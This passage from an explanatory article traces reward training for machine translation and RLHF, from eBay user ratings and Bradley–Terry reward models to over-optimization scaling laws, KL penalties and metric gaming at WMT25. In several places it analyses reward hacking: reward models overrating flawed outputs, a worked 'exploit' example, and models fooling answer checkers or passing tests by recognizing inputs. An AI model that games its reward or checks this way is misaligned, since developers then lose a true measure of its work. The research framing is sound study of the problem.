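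They trained with a policy gradient and a learned baseline, using one sample per sentence. With undistorted ratings, the average sentence score rose by 2.82 points on German–English and 1.08 on Chinese–English.

| Distortion of the ratings | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Two levels (0 or 1) | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| One fifth of the human variance | None |
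| The full human variance | About 30% smaller |
| Most harsh or generous raters | At most 10% smaller |
| Very harsh raters | Up to 35% smaller |

The method tolerates noise because errors that average to zero don't change the average update. They only make individual updates vary more, so training needs more samples.

The experiment was easier than real use in some respects. Over 95% of the sentences in the rating phase had already appeared in likelihood training, and the simulated ratings relied on reference translations that real users wouldn't have. On new sentences, training on the ratings raised BLEU by 1.82 and 0.86 points, about as much as further likelihood training on the references did (1.48 and 1.18). Most importantly, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that ratings match translation quality on average, no matter how much individual ratings vary.

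### Star ratings on eBay

That assumption failed in the first test with real users. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 star ratings of about 69,000 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Shoppers could hover over a title to see the original, then rate the translation from one to five stars. Half of the titles averaged five stars.

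Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the same translations. Their average ratings had effectively no correlation with the users' ratings (−0.05). The annotators also hardly agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Users gave one title for bean seeds an average of 1 star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved the word "King" from one variety to another, so the users may have been right.

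Shoppers may also have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase. Such influences don't average out with more ratings, unlike the noise in the simulation.

The researchers started from a translation system that had never trained on product titles and trained it to make highly rated translations from eBay's logs more probable. BLEU fell from 28.38 to 28.19. Training with the ratings randomly reassigned among the translations also gave 28.19, so the system learned nothing useful from the star ratings.

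They also trained a reward model to predict the stars. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the real ratings, whereas the same kind of model could predict BLEU with a correlation of 0.88. When they used the reward model in training, the predicted rating rose by 1.49 points from 53.93 and BLEU stayed at about 28.4, but TER, where lower is better, worsened from 57.6 to 64.3. The reward model had greatly overrated translations with serious errors. This is the same pattern as reward hacking in RLHF, here with a reward model fitted to real users' ratings.

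The logged translations themselves were more useful. Treating all of them as references raised BLEU to 34.47. Using only those with five stars gave 34.35, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The system had mainly needed examples of translated product titles, which eBay's existing system could supply without any ratings.

### Learning from searches

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with feedback that users gave without meaning to. When a Spanish-speaking shopper searches eBay, the site translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, it was presumably relevant, so the translation should contain the words in the query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock, so it contained only half of the query's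 words.

The researchers collected about 164,000 such clicks and rewarded each translated word that matched the query. They combined this reward with likelihood training on the logged translations, because otherwise the system would have learned to write only the query words.

| Training | Query words in the title | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 46.0% | 28.38 |
| Logged translations | 63.2% | 34.39 |
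| Logged translations and query reward | 68.1% | 34.52 |

Most of the improvement again came from the logged translations. The query reward added only 0.13 BLEU, though it improved TER by a point. Its clearest effect was on the share of query words in the titles. That share was also what it rewarded, but shoppers do benefit from seeing the words they typed.

A query also differs from a star rating because it contains Spanish words that the user chose for the product, so it works like a small piece of a reference translation. The system can learn from it which word to use, whereas a low rating only shows that something was wrong.

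### Stars or comparisons

If unreliable ratings were the problem on eBay, a better way of collecting feedback might help. A companion study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), compared five-point ratings with pairwise choices on 400 pairs of German–English translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair or marked no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether each rater answered consistently.

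The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Type of judgment | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, normalized for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them, but they agreed with each other no more often when comparing. Comparisons were difficult when both translations were similar or equally bad. Personal habits, such as giving high scores to everything, distorted the ratings, but normalizing them by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation corrects much of this. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters increased agreement on normalized ratings to 0.51, and keeping only the five most consistent increased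 agreement on comparisons to 0.39.

### Reward models from comparisons

A few hundred judgments can't cover all the outputs that training will produce, so Kreutzer and colleagues trained reward models to predict them. For ratings, the model simply learned to predict the average score. For comparisons they used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. It gives each output a reward r and assumes that

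P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

The model predicts that people will prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a faithful translation has a reward of 0.7 and a clumsy one has 0.4, the model predicts that people will prefer the faithful one 57% of the time. If people actually prefer it 90% of the time, the difference in rewards has to grow to about 2.2 to match. Training minimizes −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

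Only differences between rewards matter in this formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change any prediction, so a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

The translation system then trained on the reward models' scores.

| Reward | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
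| The 800 ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Overlap with references, for every output | 32.5 |

A reward model more than doubled the gain from the ratings because it could score any new translation. To prevent overfitting, the researchers trained the reward models on 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores as well as the 800 ratings. The translations with BLEU scores made up about four fifths of the training batches, so the gain of 1.1 points did not come from the ratings alone.

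The likelier reason comparisons did worse than ratings is that 400 comparisons contain less information than 800 scores. Rater noise can't explain the difference, because reward models trained on comparisons simulated from BLEU were no better at ranking translations than those trained on human comparisons. The researchers also kept the sampling temperature low, at 0.5, so that the system's translations would stay similar to those the reward model had learned from. RLHF uses a KL penalty for the same purpose.

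### Summaries that people preferred

Language model developers mostly chose comparisons anyway. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a review of translation and similar tasks, objected that nobody had evaluated how reliable such comparisons were in summarization and language modeling. This was fair for some earlier work, but OpenAI researchers were measuring that reliability at the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work throughout. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

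The task was to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons, over a hundred times as many as in the TED study, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to them. They then used PPO to train language models that had already learned to summarize through likelihood training.

People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback did even better. Its summaries were longer, which explained about a third of its advantage over a likelihood-trained model of the same size, but people still preferred them to the reference summaries about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length.

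These references were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, so beating them didn't show that a model could beat a professional. The researchers also couldn't afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality summaries for likelihood training. The *BLEUBERI* experiments later showed that much of the apparent benefit of rewards can come from training on good references.

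The comparison with ROUGE, the overlap score for summaries, is more direct. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of each post and picked the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or the reward model. When they picked by ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with the raters on 57% of pairs of summaries from likelihood-trained models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with them on 62% of those pairs. ROUGE became less informative once the summaries were good, as BLEU did with the best translation systems.

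The researchers also trained several models against an early version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had people compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, people least liked the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

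### What the KL penalty does

Stiennon and colleagues gave each output the reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, this is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The best possible policy has a simple form. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums combine into one:

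J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The product π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a distribution π*, and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

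π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each output's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and β determines how fast.

Suppose a system can produce a faithful translation with reward 0.7, a clumsy one with reward 0.4, and an exploit, such as the hotel review that fooled BLEURT, with reward 1.0. The first two rewards are accurate, but the exploit's true value is 0.

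| β | Faithful | Clumsy | Exploit | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2% | 24% | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 13% | 0.02% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.09 |

As β falls, the average reward always rises. True quality also rises at first, because probability moves from the clumsy translation to the faithful one, but quality later collapses. The exploit becomes more likely than the faithful translation when β is about 0.07. The average reward doesn't show where true quality starts to fall, so developers have to find that point with some other measure of quality.

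The penalty protects the system only because the exploit was rare at the start, and it leaves the reward model's mistake uncorrected. It would give little protection against an exploit that the starting model already produced often. The formula describes the end point of training, but a real run may stop long before that point or never sample the exploit.

### Over-optimization curves

Finding the point where further optimization lowers quality takes a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

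They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in gold reward was

R = d (a − b d)

For reinforcement learning it was

R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The KL divergence at those points is 4 and about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

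Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward and reduced the decline that followed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is not a universal measure of optimization.

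Gao and colleagues also considered why quality falls. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with high scores would partly select for favorable noise. If quality and noise varied equally, half of every increase in the score would be real, so quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score. A decline suggests instead that the reward model fails on outputs unlike those it was trained on, as BLEURT did on hotel reviews.

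Fresh comparisons should therefore help most with the decline. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gain. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that retraining their translation reward model once helped, but accuracy dropped after they retrained it again, which the formula does not predict.

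The KL penalty helped less than its common use in RLHF would suggest. At a given KL divergence, runs with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model but earned no higher gold reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

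### What later work has changed

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected outputs, but over-optimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimization and may have made it worse.

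Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy limited to a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most s√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any one prompt, so the comparisons support a gain of at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

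If log(1 + 2pM) is 4.5, for example, the gain can't exceed three standard deviations. A KL divergence of 4.5 is enough to allow that gain, and optimizing further only adds risk. The amount of optimization should therefore grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √log M, then 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only about 40%.

They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model they trained, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, but log M explained 99.0%. The result therefore mainly rules out faster growth, such as growth in proportion to M, which explained 57.1%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Of the curves described here, only the one from Stiennon and colleagues used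 human preferences to measure quality.

### Dropping the KL penalty in RLVR

Some RLVR recipes, such as *AgentMath*'s, have no KL penalty. Developers usually include one because a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar outputs, but a program that compares a final answer with the correct one is equally reliable however unusual the reasoning is. With such a program, the penalty mostly discourages changes that developers want, such as much longer reasoning, and computing it requires also running the starting model on every output.

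The formula for the best policy shows another advantage of pass-or-fail rewards. An exploit can get the same reward as a correct answer but never a higher one. The formula then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting model for any β. If the model gives correct answers 20% of the time and fools the checker 1% of the time, with a very weak penalty it ends up at about 95% and 5%. But on a difficult problem that it solves only 0.01% of the time, the same 1% exploit would end up at about 99%.

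Without a penalty, nothing fixes this ratio. Every mixture of passing outputs scores equally well, so training can drift toward any of them, including a single correct solution or a single exploit. Dropping the penalty can therefore reduce variety even when the checker is perfect.

Optimizing a reward heavily is safest when passing the check practically requires doing the task. A proof checker comes close if the model can't alter the statement it has to prove, and so does checking against an exact answer that is hard to guess. Multiple-choice questions are weaker because a model can guess, and so are software tests if a program can pass by recognizing the test inputs. Overlap scores such as ChrF, learned metrics, and language models acting as judges don't meet this standard, so developers who optimize them need either a penalty or an independent measure of quality that shows when to stop.

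### RLHF for translation

Translation has an advantage over most other uses of RLHF because COMET and similar metrics are already reward models trained on human ratings. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) used them as rewards for PPO on English–German and English–French. Ramos and colleagues first used COMET's reference-free version to pick the best few hundred thousand sentence pairs from millions.

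On the unfiltered data for one of the tasks, the COMET reward left BLEU almost unchanged (35.04 before and 35.05 after). On the filtered data, it raised BLEU from 35.45 to 35.90. In both language pairs, training on COMET gave a BLEU score about 0.35 points higher than training on BLEU did. On the first task, the reference-free version worked about as well as COMET. But these results come from automatic metrics, including the ones used as rewards.

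Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, trained a reward model without paying anyone to compare translations. They aligned published books with their professional translations and assumed that the professional translation was always better than the one from their 7-billion-parameter language model. Li and colleagues later made the same assumption about GPT-4o's translations. The reward model learned to score the professional translation higher, and PPO then trained the language model on those scores, with a KL penalty.

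Both GPT-4 and human judges preferred the RLHF model to the likelihood-trained model, in both directions between English and Chinese, though sometimes by a small margin. In one human comparison, the RLHF model won 38% of the time and lost 32%. The reward model also had to know the languages well. When the researchers started from a version of the same model with much less Chinese training, human judges preferred the likelihood-trained model on English–Chinese.

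The assumption that human translations are better did not hold for United Nations documents, which use simpler and more formulaic language. COMET scored the human version higher than the model's in only 50% of French cases and 54% of Spanish ones. Xu and colleagues therefore used COMET scores to pick the better translation in each pair and trained the reward model on those preferences. The table compares the reward-trained model with the likelihood-trained one on a standard test set.

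| Translation from English | COMET: wins and losses | GPT-4: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Into Chinese | 63% and 33% | 55% and 40% |
| Into Arabic | 55% and 45% | 53% and 45% |
| Into Russian | 52% and 45% | 49% and 46% |
| Into Spanish | 51% and 39% | 44% and 43% |
| Into French | 54% and 42% | 43% and 51% |

COMET scores improved for all five languages, but this is weak evidence of better translation because COMET had also supplied the training labels. When GPT-4 judged the translations, French got worse and Spanish hardly changed.

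Training only on English–Chinese also improved translation into the other four languages, according to both judges. For French, GPT-4 preferred the new version 54% of the time and the old one 44%, which was better than the result of training on French. A clear quality difference between the compared translations apparently mattered more than having comparisons in the language being tested.

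## Did higher scores mean better translations for readers?

Most of the gains described so far are on automatic metrics. In 2016, Google researchers building a neural system for Google Translate tried reward training as the last step and checked whether readers noticed such a gain.

### Google's 2016 experiment

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues used a sentence score called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is the lower of precision and recall, computed over all runs of one to four tokens. Precision is the fraction of the output's runs that match the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's runs that match the output. An output that is too short has low recall, so GLEU needs no brevity penalty.

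For the committee sentence, candidate A has 30 n-grams and the reference has 34. They share 24, so candidate A's GLEU is 24/34, or 0.71. Candidate B shares 10 n-grams with the reference and scores 0.29. These scores are almost identical to the BLEU+1 scores, so GLEU still ranks the translation without "not" far above the fair paraphrase.

The researchers trained the system by likelihood until it stopped improving. They then sampled 15 translations of each source sentence and subtracted the samples' mean GLEU from each sample's score as a baseline. Likelihood stayed in the objective with a weight of 0.017, which was enough to make the likelihood term about as large as a GLEU score. The system's average loss was about 1.45 per token, so a 25-token sentence had a total loss of about 36, or 0.6 after weighting.

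| System | BLEU, likelihood only | BLEU with reward training |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, one model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, one model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

On English–German, reward training had added about 0.4 BLEU on the development set, but the gain did not carry over to the test set.

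Changes to beam search also produced part of the English–French gain without reward training. The researchers added two corrections, one for length and one that penalizes leaving source words untranslated. These raised the likelihood-trained model's BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 31.4. The reward-trained model scored 32.0 without the corrections and 32.2 with them. Reward training therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search but only 0.8 with the corrections, presumably because reward training and the corrections fixed the same omissions and repetitions.

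For the human evaluation, raters saw four French translations side by side for each of 500 English sentences and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Google's researchers offered three possible explanations. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match people's judgments of quality. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

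### What 500 sentences could detect

The first two explanations can be checked roughly, but the calculation needs an assumption because the researchers did not publish how much the ratings varied from sentence to sentence. Raters saw both neural translations of each sentence, so the standard error depends on how much the difference between the two ratings varied. If that difference has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of its average is s/√500. The observed average difference was −0.02.

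| Assumed standard deviation | 95% interval for the true difference | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.11 to +0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | −0.15 to +0.11 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | −0.20 to +0.16 | 0.25 |

For comparison, the first neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system and its rating was 0.59 higher, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by 0.14. The interval rules out a gain that large if the standard deviation is 1.0 or 1.5, but not if it is 2.0.

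That rate is probably too high, though. Neural systems were much more fluent than phrase-based ones, and BLEU captures only part of that difference, so a BLEU point may be worth less when both systems are neural. If the true gain was 0.05, the researchers would have needed over 3,000 sentences to detect it reliably, even with the smallest spread in the table. Their result is good evidence that readers gained little from the extra BLEU, but it doesn't rule out a small gain.

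Evaluators noticed larger gains more easily. They clearly preferred Shen and colleagues' minimum risk training when reading Chinese–English translations, where BLEU had risen by up to seven points.

In 2017, Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher used ROUGE as a reward to train a summarizer. The version trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE scores, but people found its summaries less readable than those of the likelihood-trained version. Training on both objectives produced the most readable summaries, with somewhat lower ROUGE scores than training on the reward alone. Google's translation system also had a likelihood term, which may be why its translations did not get noticeably worse.

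### Why researchers kept using BLEU

By 2016, researchers had been criticizing BLEU for a decade, yet most went on reporting it and little else. One reason was the time human evaluation takes. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists 7,524 human ratings for English–Chinese alone, at an average of 96 seconds each, or about 200 hours of work to compare 19 sets of translations. BLEU takes seconds, so a researcher can compute it for every version of a system.

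BLEU also let researchers compare their results with those in earlier papers, although Post's work on inconsistent scoring showed that many of these comparisons were unsound. Researchers who didn't report BLEU couldn't make them at all. Benjamin Marie and colleagues examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that almost all reported BLEU and about three quarters used no other automatic metric. When nearly every paper reports BLEU, an author who leaves it out has to explain why.

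Also in 2021, Tom Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft compared metrics with human judgments of thousands of systems. They concluded that relying on BLEU had led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy, and they recommended COMET as the main metric.

Overlap scores still have one practical advantage. They need only a reference translation, while a learned metric also needs a pretrained model that knows the language. The organizers of WMT25, the 2025 round of the annual translation evaluation, used several learned metrics for most languages but only ChrF++, a variant of ChrF, for Bhojpuri and Maasai. Nobody had established that the learned metrics were reliable for those two languages.

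### Optimizing a metric without training

Moving from BLEU to learned metrics did not settle whether higher scores help readers. Some of the best evidence comes from systems that optimize a metric only when they choose a translation. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which generates several translations and keeps the one that a quality-estimation metric scores highest. Gao and colleagues used the same method with a reward model in their over-optimization experiments.

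For metrics that need a reference, researchers use minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the samples serve as each other's references. The score of a candidate y is

(1/n) Σ u(y, y′), summed over the n samples y′

Here u is the metric. The method picks the candidate that most resembles what the model usually writes. This filters out mistakes that occur in only one or two samples, but it can't correct a mistake that most samples share. If most translations of the committee sentence omitted "not", the chosen translation would probably omit it too. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 128 samples require about 16,000 comparisons.

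In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) applied both methods to 128 samples per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They scored the results with many metrics and had professional raters mark the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. In the table, lower is better for MetricX and the two human columns. The automatic scores are averages over 14 language pairs.

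| How the translation was chosen | MetricX | XCOMET | Sentence BLEU | Human error score | Accuracy errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.58 | 82.3 | 26.4 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 18.1 | 1.59 | 0.98 |
| Best of 128, MetricX without references | 0.90 | 84.4 | 17.6 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, several metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 25.7 | 1.27 | 0.70 |

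Choosing translations by MetricX cut their MetricX error score by more than half, but the raters found slightly more errors in them than in translations from greedy search. The raters found the translations chosen by the version of MetricX that doesn't use references clearly worse than the greedy ones. XCOMET wasn't used to choose either set, yet it scored both higher than the greedy translations. Testing with a second learned metric would therefore have wrongly suggested that the translations had improved.

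In a Chinese story about an online purchase, for example, the buyer asks whether an item has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MetricX gave this mistranslation a lower error score (0.26) than the correct greedy translation (0.66). The human rater penalized the mistranslation 10 points for accuracy.

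Combining metrics worked much better. For the last row of the table, the researchers ranked the 128 candidates on each metric and picked the one with the best average rank. The ranking used both learned metrics and overlap scores, but leaving out the overlap scores gave nearly the same human error score (1.28). Combining metrics had also stopped the hotel reviews that came from optimizing BLEURT.

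These results conflict with earlier studies, in which raters preferred translations from minimum Bayes risk decoding with a single metric to those from ordinary search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came mostly from fluency, and that large language models are now fluent enough without this decoding that raters notice the loss of accuracy. Only one rater judged each translation, but the same rater judged all versions of a passage, so a strict rater would not have put one method at a disadvantage.

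### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem metric interference, which means using the same metric or a related one both to build a system and to judge it. The paper calls interference direct when the metric picks the final output and indirect when it affects training.

For the indirect kind, they used each of three metrics to select 80,000 training sentence pairs out of 10 million, then finetuned a small model on each selection. These models beat one trained on a random sample on most metrics, including overlap scores, so the improvement was probably real. But on each of the three metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest, which made it hard to tell which selection was best.

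The effects were stronger when the same metric was used to choose translations and to score them. On English–Chinese, choosing from 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 and lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. Even for sentences whose ChrF score didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. According to a published conversion from metric gains to human preferences, a 2-point gain would normally mean a 95% chance that people prefer the new system, but the conversion assumes that nobody has optimized the metric.

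Choosing translations by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less, because the two metrics learned from similar human ratings and share some mistakes. The same distortion appeared in the 2024 WMT evaluation. Tower-v2, which used COMET for minimum Bayes risk decoding, came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct for interference without new human ratings, using a method called MintAdjust. It learns from the translations of a system that did not use COMET, predicting their COMET scores from several other metrics. It then replaces the optimized system's inflated COMET scores with its predictions. They tested the method on Tower-v2 by measuring how closely the corrected scores matched human judgments about which of two systems was better, and how confident those judgments were.

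| Method | All comparisons | Comparisons with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Overall the correction made practically no difference, and it helped only slightly among strong systems. Some variants did better. One that learned from all the other systems and used only metrics that need a reference reached 0.866, but a simple average of those metrics, with no correction, reached 0.846. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from dropping the metrics that work without references. Switching from COMET to MetricX, as is usually advised, made the evaluation slightly worse.

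### WMT25

The largest recent test of whether metrics still track quality was WMT25, which ranked entries from 36 teams by automatic scores in August 2025, before the human results were in. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in that ranking in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri.

For most languages, the automatic ranking averaged five scores, three from learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A) that graded the translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which announced the ranking, warned that some entrants had optimized for these metrics, and that averaging might not solve the problem because learned metrics tend to agree with each other.

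Shy-hunyuan-MT was such an entry. In *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a general model on translation data, finetuned it by likelihood, and then trained it with GRPO. The reward was 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the objective included a KL penalty. They then generated five candidates for each text and optimized the same reward again, training a second model to pick one of them or write a new translation based on all five.

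The table compares it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the human judges rated best. In the automatic ranking, 1 is the best possible value. The human scores run from 0 to 100.

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT: automatic | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human | Gemini: automatic | Gemini: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
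| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 94.9 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, which the automatic ranking put first, was a good system but not the best in the human evaluation. Leaving aside the human translations, it was among the five highest-scoring systems in 13 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, a strong result for a model of its size. It had the highest human score of any system only on English–Korean, where its lead over Gemini was not statistically significant. Kocmi and colleagues write that it did considerably worse than the top systems, which is true for some languages but too harsh overall.

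The individual scores for English–Czech suggest where the error came from.

| English–Czech | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| MetricX (closer to zero is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Human judges | 87.1 | 88.7 |

All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead, including the two that weren't in its reward. Both language models gave the same ranking as the human judges, although Command A's scores were almost equal. The scores for Egyptian Arabic split the same way. We would expect this split if training on XCOMET had also inflated scores on related metrics. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the reward may explain the discrepancy. Their caution seems right because Zheng and colleagues report scores only for the finished system, so the effect of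 reward training can't be separated from that of the other steps.

The Egyptian Arabic result has a different explanation. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Most learned metrics do not take the intended language or dialect as input, so they could not penalize the wrong one. Like Shy-hunyuan-MT, two other systems near the top of the automatic ranking received low human scores, 3.2 for Algharb and 3.7 for GemTrans. GPT-4.1 ranked lower automatically but received a human score of 77.0.

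Ranking systems by overlap with a reference did not always match human judgment either. On English–Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT and IRB-MT had nearly equal ChrF++ scores, 28.8 and 28.9, but human judges gave them 1.7 and 59.6.

The organizers could have people judge only about 19 sets of translations per language pair, and they chose the systems largely by their rank on automatic metrics. A team that optimized those metrics therefore improved its chances of being judged by people. For the remaining systems, the automatic ranking became the official result.

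### How reliable the human ratings were

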